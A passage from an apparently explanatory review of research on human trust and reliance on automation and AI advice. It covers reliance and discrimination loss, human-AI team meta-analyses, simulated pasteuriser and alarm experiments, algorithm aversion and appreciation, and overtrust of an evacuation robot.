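| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted |

The officer got 78 cases right, but she would have got 80 right if she had followed the machine every time. Yet on the traditional view, she over-relied 16 times and under-relied 6 times, which suggests that she should follow the machine less.

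### Misplaced reliance and failure to tell cases apart

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identified a contradiction in published experiments. When a team does worse than its machine alone, researchers conclude that people relied on the machine too little, yet the same data show that most of the errors came from accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up how often a person follows the machine with how well they choose when to follow it.

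They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the machine's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and picks one. The comparison uses four quantities:

- The baseline, R₀, is the best result from always following the same source. In the example it is the machine's 80.
- The benchmark, R, is the ideal decision-maker's result using all the information in each case. It is 90 if that information always reveals who is right.
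- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best result for someone who follows the machine exactly as often as the person did.
- B is the person's actual result, here 78.

The reliance loss is (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀), and the discrimination loss is (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀). The officer and the ideal decision-maker both follow the machine in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so Rᵐ is also 90. Her reliance loss is 0 and her discrimination loss is 12/10, or 1.2. She loses 12 cases, which is more than the 10 that a perfect combination of officer and machine could have gained.

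An officer who always followed the machine would have too high a reliance level, with a reliance loss of 1, but her discrimination loss would be 0. She would get 80 cases right, two more than the officer whose reliance level was perfect.

This is why correct average trust is not enough. Suppose the first officer correctly expects the machine to be right 80% of the time and knows that she is right 70% of the time. If that is all she knows, her best policy is to follow the machine every time and be right 80% of the time. To do better, she needs enough resolution to tell which of its answers are right.

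The benchmark depends on what the person could have known. If nothing in the 30 disagreements indicated who was right, the ideal decision-maker would always follow the machine, and someone who followed it only two-thirds of the time would be relying on it too little. The same level of reliance can therefore be ideal in one experiment and too low in another.

Guo and colleagues applied their measure to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from a law school entrance test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than the people or the AI alone, but explanations from the AI did not improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants relied on it too much, but found that this lowered their performance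 only slightly, far less than accepting its advice on the wrong questions did.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan, participants tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even ideally combining their answers with the AI's would have improved little on the AI alone. The experiment was therefore very unlikely to find a team that outperformed its AI.

These estimates of discrimination loss are probably too high, because Guo and colleagues assumed in their main analysis that the ideal decision-maker could learn everything about each case from the experiment's own data. That is close to giving her hindsight. They report that a more cautious method, which grouped similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

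### Calibration within a team

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. They define a predictor as calibrated for a given way of grouping cases if its stated probabilities match the results within each group. If the vessel identifier described earlier always stated its overall accuracy of 62%, it would be calibrated for the watch as a whole but not for clear weather or fog separately.

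They assume the person and the machine are each calibrated for some grouping, and examine what happens when a program combines their predictions. They prove that the methods they studied can preserve the machine's calibration but generally lose the person's. One reason is that the person supplies only an answer. An officer who is 55% sure and one who is 99% sure both report "cargo ship", so the program cannot tell how sure either one was.

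A program can instead delegate each case to either the person or the machine. This leaves their predictions unchanged, but the program has to identify the cases where each is better. That becomes harder as the person becomes more expert, and impossible when she uses information the program cannot access, such as the sound of a ship's horn. In the judge-advisor design, the officer has to make this choice herself, and she may not know where the machine is better.

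The same reasoning may explain why displaying a machine's calibrated confidence has not reliably improved people's decisions. Suppose a machine states 70% confidence in 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. In 30 of the 100 cases, the officer has heard a horn that the machine cannot hear, and the machine is right in only 10 of those. It is right in 60 of the other 70. The displayed 70% is accurate overall but much too high for the cases with a horn and too low for the rest. She would need a confidence score calibrated for each group of cases that she can tell apart.

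### Novices and experts

Experiments on appropriate reliance mostly use people with little knowledge of the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used novices, such as workers recruited online. Seven used simulated AI instead of a working system. Most measured a single session, although users' reliance may change as they learn how a machine behaves.

Of the studies that tried to improve appropriate reliance, seven reported a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no clear effect. Some of this variation could come from the measures, since a change that raises relative AI reliance can lower relative self-reliance. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed correct answer, so the results provide little evidence about reliance on AI for open-ended work such as writing.

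In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked repeatedly with 16 AI agents. Before each round, a team picked two agents, which it knew only by nicknames. Some questions tested delegation by letting an agent answer for the team before the players saw its answer. A wrong answer could lose the team points, so teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game.

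Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Teams captured 79% of the gain available to somebody who knew in advance how the agents would perform. Their timing was poor, however. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, often after the agent had already cost the team points. The other 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average in a 20-question game. (The paper also states that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which is impossible given these figures, because the early decisions could bring the average to no more than 1.8.)

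Other questions followed the judge-advisor design. The players agreed on an answer, saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% for the first answers to 81.7% for the final ones. Someone who always knew which of the two agents to follow would have scored 77.6%. Teams that started with a wrong answer failed to switch to an agent's correct one 3.9% of the time. Teams that started with a correct answer gave it up for an agent's wrong one 1.7% of the time.

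These error rates are less impressive than they look. In about half the cases, the players had no answer or were unsure of it, so they had little reason to resist the agents. The 1.7% is a share of all cases where the players started with a correct answer, including those where the agents agreed with them and so could not mislead them. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time. The 3.9% is uncertain because the paper also reports that teams adopted correct AI answers 94.4% of the time, which would make the rate 5.6%.

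The averages also hide a serious weakness. When one agent repeated the players' wrong answer, the players failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When the players and the AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the agents' stated confidence did hardly better than chance. But teams got better with practice at choosing between agents that disagreed with each other, and their success rate rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

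This is encouraging evidence that experts can learn to tell good advice from bad, though the study was small and observational. The question writers deliberately included topics on which people and AI have different weaknesses, which gave the teams more to gain from working together.

### Monitoring

When a machine acts without giving advice, there is no first answer to compare with a final one, but researchers can observe how people supervise the machine. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) lists behaviours that earlier studies treated as signs of trust, including how often people verify the machine's work, how often they intervene and how quickly they respond.

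An eye tracker can record how often and for how long an operator looks at the machine's display. She may check an autopilot less because she trusts it or because she is busy. She may also look at the display without noticing a fault. A researcher can call her monitoring inadequate only after working out how often the display needs checking. If a fault takes ten minutes to become dangerous and she needs two minutes to correct it, a glance every five minutes is enough.

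Goroza and colleagues planned to measure delegation more directly and published their design before they had results. Participants sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to a robot called Otto, whose capability is set at 20%, 50% or 80%. The researchers want to compare the share delegated with Otto's capability, but a match between the two would not prove that reliance was appropriate. The belt speed is set so that each participant can sort 80% of the pieces alone, and a participant who can keep up that output does well by giving Otto the remaining 20% at all three levels of capability.

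### Whether teams do better than their best member

The officer who got 78 cases right did better than she would have alone but worse than her machine, which is a common result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

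The result depended heavily on who was better. When people outperformed the AI, teams outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

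Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but a simple preference for one's own answers could produce the same pattern. Suppose an officer has a relative AI reliance of 0.5 and a relative self-reliance of 0.8 throughout. With the original 100 cases, she gets 60 + 10 + 8 = 78 right, two fewer than the machine alone. If the numbers were swapped, so that only the machine was right in 10 cases and only the officer in 20, she would get 60 + 5 + 16 = 81 right, one more than the 80 she would get alone, even though she was no better at telling good advice from bad.

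The average loss does not mean that combining people and AI is a mistake, because the experiments varied enormously and about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. For tasks in which people created something, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. Teams also have little room to improve on the AI when it is much better than the participants, as in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

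Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. In 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, and in these the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). This shortfall has therefore persisted with newer systems, at least in the peer-reviewed experiments that measured it.

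One finding changed in the update. Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis but were now associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is only a correlation across studies, and a team can outperform a person alone without better discrimination. AI agents carried out the update's search, screening and data extraction. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so errors in the individual figures are likely.

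Teams gained more in both comparisons when people and AI divided the work. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested one such division. Their AI checked 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy and judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters were right 71.3% of the time. Giving the raters those 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

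In this arrangement the AI's confidence score determined whether to rely on the AI or the raters, so no rater had to judge when to trust the machine. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they reported the result on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters could also see evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict. But even this evidence stopped helping as the raters became more practised.

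## Experiments that vary the machine's performance

People who trust a machine more tend to rely on it more, but records of their behaviour cannot show whether the machine's performance caused their trust or their reliance. Experimenters can test this by giving one group an accurate machine and another a faulty one, or by making a machine fail partway through a session, and then comparing what people report and do.

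### The simulated pasteuriser

Many of the early experiments used a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. A pump sends raw milk from a vat through a heater, and a valve sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C counts as pasteurised, cooler milk goes round again, and hotter milk goes to waste. The operator controls the heater by hand, but can set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

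In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) varied whether the pump delivered the requested flow and whether its display reported the flow correctly. Any sign of incompetence reduced operators' trust, even an error that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component but not to independent components. Operators used the automation they trusted, and monitored it less than automation they distrusted.

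In Muir's theory, trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Her experiments with Moray are best known for finding the reverse order. Muir and Moray asked operators to rate all three separately, and calculated which rating best predicted overall trust at successive points as the operators gained experience. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, then predictability.

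Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with a reprogrammed plant. The pump's response and its display could each be exact, 10% too high or randomly wrong, which made nine versions of the plant. Lee and colleagues expected faith to come first again, a prediction they had set out beforehand in *Revisiting Trust in Machines*. Twelve male students took part, but three of them crashed the plant, which left nine to analyse. Dependability turned out to be the best predictor at every point. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating accounted for:

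| Point in the experiment | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| First training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| Last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| Final run of the plant without errors | 69% | 90% | 52% |

The wording of the questions may explain part of this result, because the questions about overall trust and dependability were nearly the same. Lee measured overall trust by asking how much operators trusted the pump, and dependability by asking how much they could "count on the pump to do its job".

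Nine people are also too few to establish an order. At the first use of the automatic pump, the correlation between faith and overall trust was about 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.92, so faith could have mattered hardly at all or a great deal.

In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran two more experiments, one with engineering students like those in the original study. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later. So neither the order Muir predicted nor its reverse has held up. All this evidence comes from correlations between ratings that the same people gave at the same time, so it is weaker than the evidence about how errors affect trust.

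Jieun Lee only partly confirmed the effects of errors. Trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one, but errors in the pump's response had no significant overall effect. These errors were probably harder to notice than those in Muir and Moray's experiment. The pump ran at 20 litres a second, whereas the original plant's display had shown 80, so a 10% error came to 2 litres instead of 8. Six of the nine operators ran the pump in a single mode throughout, three by hand and three on automatic, so any change in their trust did not affect how they controlled it.

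### Faults, recovery and self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray used the pasteuriser to study what happens to trust after a fault, and published the results in 1992 and 1994. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments. In the first, both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials, not just the trial where they began.

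After a brief fault, trust fell and then gradually recovered. When the fault continued, trust fell until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it, then began to rise even though the machine was still faulty. This rise is not necessarily overtrust, because an operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10% too much can compensate by asking for 9% less. Muir and Moray similarly found that a small fault with unpredictable effects could reduce trust more than a large but constant one.

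However, trust did not fully return to its earlier level. One likely reason is that an operator who has switched to manual control cannot see whether the automatic controller is working again. By contrast, an operator can compare an alarm with the raw data even if she never acts on it. Lewandowsky and colleagues found in *The dynamics of trust* that trust fell quickly after performance declined, whether participants believed an automatic controller or another person was running the pump.

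Whether a fall in trust changes an operator's behaviour depends on her confidence in her own manual control. Suppose she rates her trust in the controller at 8 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 5, and uses the controller as long as her trust is higher. A fault that lowers her trust to 6 doesn't change what she does, but a second fault that lowers it to 4 makes her switch entirely to manual control. Both faults lowered her trust by 2 points, but someone who watched only her use of the controls would miss the first drop.

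In John Lee's second experiment, a statistical model based on trust and self-confidence accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. The model also included each operator's personal bias towards manual or automatic control. This bias can largely predict the choices of somebody who nearly always prefers manual control, even if her trust never changes, so the percentages overstate the role of trust. In the third experiment, the model also worked under different faults, and the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

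### Steady and changing reliability

People generally trust a machine more when it is more reliable. Bobko, Hirshfield and Eloy, for example, found this in a simulated team of people and software agents. But whether people notice a machine's failures can depend more on how steady its performance is than on how good it is.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe the same kind of experiment in more detail, with 24 participants. Four gauges showed 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The automation caught either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%), and participants had about ten seconds to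 catch each one it missed. The catch rate stayed the same throughout for one group and alternated between high and low from block to block for the other.

The two groups started at about the same level. After the fourth block, people with the changing machine were catching more than 80% of the failures, while people with the steady machine were still catching far fewer. Surprisingly, whether the steady machine was good or poor made no significant difference. The changing machine's reliability averaged about 72%, between those of the two steady machines, so average reliability cannot explain the gap between the groups.

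The researchers attributed the missed failures to complacency. They reasoned that when a machine's performance stays constant, people soon form a fixed view of it and stop questioning that view. But a missed failure does not prove overtrust. The experimenters had told participants to focus on the two manual tasks, and it can be sensible to spend little time checking a machine that rarely fails. This explanation fits the good steady machine better than the poor one, which missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes.

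Workload partly explained the poor monitoring. When monitoring was their only task, participants in the 1993 study caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was steady. Parasuraman and his colleagues later found that monitoring under multiple tasks was also poor among experienced pilots and when failures were infrequent. They found that spending ten minutes monitoring the engine by hand made people substantially better at catching the automation's failures afterwards.

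Real aircraft systems fail much less often than the simulated ones did. If the automation had caught 99% of malfunctions, it would have missed one about once an hour instead of two to seven times in ten minutes. Pilots therefore get much less practice at catching failures than the participants did, and fewer reminders that failures happen.

### When an aid is worse than none

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon asked in a 2007 review how reliable an alarm or other diagnostic aid must be to be worth having. They used 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance, from 20 studies, to fit a line relating the aid's benefit to its reliability. The benefit reached zero at a reliability of about 70%. Below that level, people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

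This figure is an average over the tasks that researchers happened to study, so it should not serve as a general standard. The break-even point depends on how well people perform without the aid. Following an aid that is right 70% of the time would help an officer who identifies 60% of vessels correctly but hurt one who identifies 90%. Accuracy can also be a poor guide when faults are rare, because an alarm can be 99% accurate and still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Wickens and Dixon also found that reliability affected performance more under high workload, when people depended more on the aid to protect their other tasks.

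A poor aid can do harm only if people depend on it, and they often do. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold for harm at around 75% reliability and cites evidence that people may go on depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it. There seems to be no fixed level of reliability at which trust collapses. Researchers have found it dropping steeply below 90% in one experiment, 70% in another and 60% in a third.

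People also make too little use of good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgments with an aid whose sensitivity, or d′, was 3. This means that the aid's evidence is, on average, three standard deviations higher when a target is present than when it is absent. With a neutral threshold, such an aid is right about 93% of the time. Yet the human-machine teams did nearly as badly as the least efficient method of combining judgments that the researchers modelled, and they were less efficient than pairs of people. If people depend too much on bad aids and too little on good ones, their reliance varies less than the quality of the aids, which is a form of poor resolution.

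### False alarms and misses

Equally accurate aids can make different kinds of error, depending on how much evidence the designer requires before an aid sounds an alarm. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) studied this choice in a simulator for unmanned aircraft. An aid with a d′ of 3 and a neutral threshold misses 6.7% of targets and gives a false alarm in 6.7% of cases without a target. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation reduces misses to 2.3% but increases false alarms to 15.9%. Raising it from neutral by the same amount results in 15.9% misses and 2.3% false alarms.

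The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, is not acting while the alarm is silent. An officer who complies with a collision warning changes course when it sounds, and one who relies on it in this sense does not keep a lookout while it is quiet. On the simplest view, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

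Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this view in 2007 with 32 undergraduates, who tracked a target and monitored a system with the help of an alarm. An alarm prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, as expected. An alarm prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it hurt overall performance more. One possible reason is that every false alarm interrupts the operator, whereas she may never notice a miss if she is busy.

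When an alarm sounds too often, relying less on its silence can be a mistake. If half of all cases contain a target, the chance that a target is present when the aid is silent is 6.7% with the neutral threshold but only 2.7% with the lower one. The silence of the aid with more false alarms is therefore more reliable, and an operator who has decided that it is a bad alarm will waste time checking.

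Aids that recommend a diagnosis can also fail in two ways, by giving wrong advice or by giving none. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two when the aid first failed after a series of correct recommendations. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice. People who receive no advice at least know that they have to work out the problem themselves.

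### Easy errors and early errors

People judge a machine's errors partly by how hard the task looks to them. In experiments that Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published in 2006, participants searched for targets with an automated aid that made errors either on easy cases or only on hard ones. Participants who saw it make errors on easy cases trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the hard cases, where they needed it most, and performed worse overall.

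This would be a reasonable inference about a person. A radiographer who overlooks an obvious fracture will probably overlook a faint one too. But different cases may be hard for a machine. An aid that misses a large ship because the ship is an unusual colour might still detect small boats better than any officer. To calibrate her trust, an officer would need to check whether the aid is right on hard cases, which are the ones she is least able to judge.

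The timing of failures also affects trust. Fox and Boehm-Davis found in 1998 that people who began with an unreliable machine trusted it and relied on it less even after it had improved. Trust was more resilient when reliability started high and then declined. Early experience can therefore lead to undertrust in a machine that improves and overtrust in one that gets worse.

The effect of such miscalibration on performance is less clear. In 2015, Merritt, Lee and colleagues used automation whose reliability changed in steps between 80% and 95%. How closely people's trust followed these changes was only weakly related to their performance and to the number of failures they detected. This may be because following the machine was a good policy at every level of reliability. Calibration should matter more when a machine's reliability crosses the level below which the user would do better alone.

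### Errors that users can learn

An officer can work around a machine's errors if she knows when they occur. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues call the line between the cases a machine gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They studied two properties of this boundary. It is parsimonious if a short rule can describe it, such as "the machine fails on blue squares". It is stochastic if the rule does not always hold, so the machine gets some blue squares right or some other objects wrong.

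Participants recruited online inspected objects on a simulated assembly line. For each object, they could accept the machine's recommendation or do the work themselves. They did better when the machine's errors followed a simple rule and when the rule held consistently. They did worse when the objects had more features, because there were more possible rules to consider. The experiment tested predictability, meaning what a user can anticipate, separately from how often the machine was right.

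A user who has learned a machine's error boundary can misjudge when to rely on the machine after it changes. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and found that an update that made the machine more accurate could make the team perform worse. In an invented example, an aid judges 100 vessels, 20 of them in fog, and gets all the foggy cases wrong and the other 80 right. Its officer follows the aid except in fog, where she makes the judgement herself and is right 80% of the time. She gets 16 foggy cases right, so the team gets 96 right in total.

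The developers then raise the aid's accuracy to 85%. It now makes 5 errors in fog but 10 new ones in clear weather. The officer still takes over in fog and judges 16 cases correctly, but she accepts all 10 of the aid's new errors in clear weather. The team's score falls from 96 to 86, although the aid's accuracy has risen by 5 percentage points.

Bansal and colleagues measured the compatibility of an update by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example this is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three datasets on high-stakes decisions. They proposed a training method that adds a penalty for each error on a case the old version got right. A developer can set the size of this penalty, but a larger one may reduce accuracy.

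A compatible update can also fail to improve the team's performance. If the update had removed 5 errors in fog and added none, the officer would still have taken over in fog, and the team would still have got 96 right. She would benefit from the better aid only if she found out which foggy cases it could now handle. An incompatible update might be the better choice in the long run if its errors are easy to learn and the developers tell users about them.

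### Models of how trust changes

The simplest model of trust over time equates trust with the share of the machine's results so far that were correct. After 8 successes and 2 failures, an officer's trust is 8/10, or 0.80. One more failure lowers it to 8/11, or 0.73.

Failures often affect trust more than successes do. If the new failure counts as much as three ordinary results, her trust falls to 8/13, or 0.62. If all her failures had counted three times as much from the start, her trust would have been 0.57 before the new failure and 0.47 after it. With that weighting, she would undertrust a machine that is right 80% of the time, however long she used it.

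Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang used a more flexible version of this model in 2021. They treated trust as a beta distribution, whose mean is α/(α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a different fixed amount to β. They estimated both amounts and the starting values of α and β separately for each person. They tested the model on data from 39 people who had worked with simulated drones. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions had a root mean square error of 0.072, lower than that of earlier models.

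Guo and Yang found that some people updated their trust much as the model assumed, but other people's trust swung up and down or stayed low whatever the drones did. Small average errors are easier to achieve when trust changes slowly, because each rating is then close to the last, and a good fit does not show that people really keep a count.

In a counting model, eight successes and two failures produce the same trust in any order, even if failures have extra weight, but Fox and Boehm-Davis found that early failures do lasting damage to trust. A counting model can reproduce this finding if people stop using a machine they distrust. Suppose an officer starts as if she had already seen one success and one failure, so her trust is 0.50, and she uses the machine only while her trust is at least 0.40. If the two failures come last, she ends with a trust of 9/12, or 0.75. If a failure comes first,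 her trust drops to 1/3, so she stops using the machine and never sees the eight successes.

A running count also responds more slowly as trials accumulate. After 80 successes and 20 failures, another failure lowers trust only from 0.80 to 0.79. This is sensible if the machine never changes, but after an update most of the record comes from the old version. John Lee's time-series models give more weight to recent trials, so they can follow such a change, but they can also respond too strongly to a short run of chance failures.

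### Combining the experiments

A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues covered ten correlational studies of trust in robots and eleven experiments. The average correlation was 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in trust. The average experimental effect was 0.71 standard deviations. The robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, the environment had a moderate one, and there was little evidence that characteristics of the person mattered.

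Such a ranking depends on what researchers chose to vary. A comparison between 56% and 88% reliability will probably produce a larger effect than one between 85% and 95%, so performance looks more important when experimenters compare levels that are further apart. Few of the studies available in 2011 had examined characteristics of the person. In a 2021 update that drew on more studies, Hancock and colleagues found significant influences on trust in all three categories, including the person. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that performance affects trust, but weaker evidence that it matters more than anything else.

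Most participants in this research were students or people recruited online, who may not respond as professionals do. In Victor Riley's 1996 comparison, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, and the students had more confidence in themselves. Participants also usually work with a machine for only a few hours, and nobody gets hurt if they misjudge it. In 2018, Balfe and colleagues reported that predictability was an important factor in professional rail operators' trust in the automation they used at work. Jieun Lee suggests that the students in the pasteuriser experiment may have given more weight to dependability because they perceived little risk, knowing that the plant was a simulation and that mistakes carried no penalty.

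## Experiments that vary what people expect

People have expectations about a machine before they see it work. A ship's officer may have read the maker's brochure, heard a colleague complain about the machine, or used a similar one on another ship. Experimenters can test how much these expectations matter by keeping the machine the same and changing what people believe about it. If two groups receive identical advice and one group follows more of it, the quality of the advice cannot explain the difference.

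In these experiments too, a change in average trust or reliance is not evidence that people have become better at telling good advice from bad.

### Expecting near-perfect automation

Some researchers think people expect automation to be almost flawless, an expectation called the "perfect automation schema". If so, a visible error may damage trust more than it should. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) tested this in three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at pictures of terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted it even if it was reliable.

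Some loss of trust is reasonable when a machine falls short of high expectations. Suppose an officer expects an aid to be right 99% of the time, and it makes two errors in its first ten cases. An aid that accurate would make two or more errors in only about one in 230 sets of ten cases, so she should conclude that she overestimated it. An officer who expected 90% accuracy has much less reason to revise that estimate, because a 90% accurate aid makes two or more errors in about a quarter of such sets. The students, however, lowered their trust too far.

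Telling the students why the aid might err prevented this. However, it increased their trust and reliance whether or not the aid deserved it, which helped students who had a good aid and misled those who had a bad one.

The evidence for the schema is mixed. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues point to newer research that contradicts it. In their own experiment, which used a simulated medical X-ray task, they told participants that their support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People may trust an AI more than a novice but less than an expert, so an experiment with only one human adviser could find a preference for either machines or people, depending on how skilled the human seemed.

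### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied what happens when people see a statistical model make mistakes. In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They had to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates, using information from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

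Before the main task, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One saw the model's predictions for 15 students and the true results, another made its own predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students. They earned $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the true result.

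People who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies, which had 2,367 participants in total, so rejecting it cost people money on average. In one study the alternative was another participant's predictions, so attachment to their own judgement cannot explain the whole effect. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the effect to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

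Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, but some participants believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it was the average guess of earlier participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on the people's.

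Both groups received the same number, so a difference in accuracy could not justify treating it differently. The true weight was 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to adopt the advice in full. People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still trust it too little.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because people in both favoured an algorithm they had not yet seen err. Participants in the weight experiment received one piece of advice and did not see the algorithm's mistakes. The control groups of Dietvorst and colleagues had not seen the model's mistakes either, and Logg and colleagues point out that these groups also chose the model more often than the human.

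How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In the weight experiment, people used advice from either an algorithm or other people, whereas many participants in the earlier studies had to choose between a model's judgment and their own. People tend to give too little weight to anyone's advice compared with their own opinion. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. The preference was also weaker among national security professionals who made forecasts for a living. They relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

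Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another proposal, that people welcome algorithms when deciding for others but not for themselves. The proposal does not fit these two experiments well, because participants in both could earn money for their own accuracy.

The form of the decision may also contribute. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to hand over all ten predictions or none, while the participants guessing weights could move part of the way towards the advice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing only small adjustments gives people some control but limits how much they can worsen a good forecast. People can make these adjustments without knowing which forecasts are wrong, so greater use of the algorithm is not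 evidence that they are better at telling good forecasts from bad ones.

Averages can also hide stable differences between people. *In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary findings that people split about evenly between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not respond to the information. Telling people about a machine's record may therefore correct only some users' expectations.

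### Following a faulty robot

People do not always avoid a machine after seeing it fail. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide participants to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot navigated badly on the way. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When participants left the room, the robot directed them to an exit they had not used, but they could also leave the way they had come in.

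All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it navigate badly. Thirteen people is a small sample, but if fewer than 79% of people would follow a robot after seeing it navigate badly, all 13 would do so less than 5% of the time. In another, exploratory test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had entered.

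The people in the robot experiment had a reason to distrust the robot and a familiar alternative, yet they behaved very differently from those who abandoned the statistical model. They may have seen the robot as emergency equipment and assumed it was designed for fires, so its purpose mattered more to them than its performance. They also had only seconds to decide, whereas the people predicting students' success had time to think.

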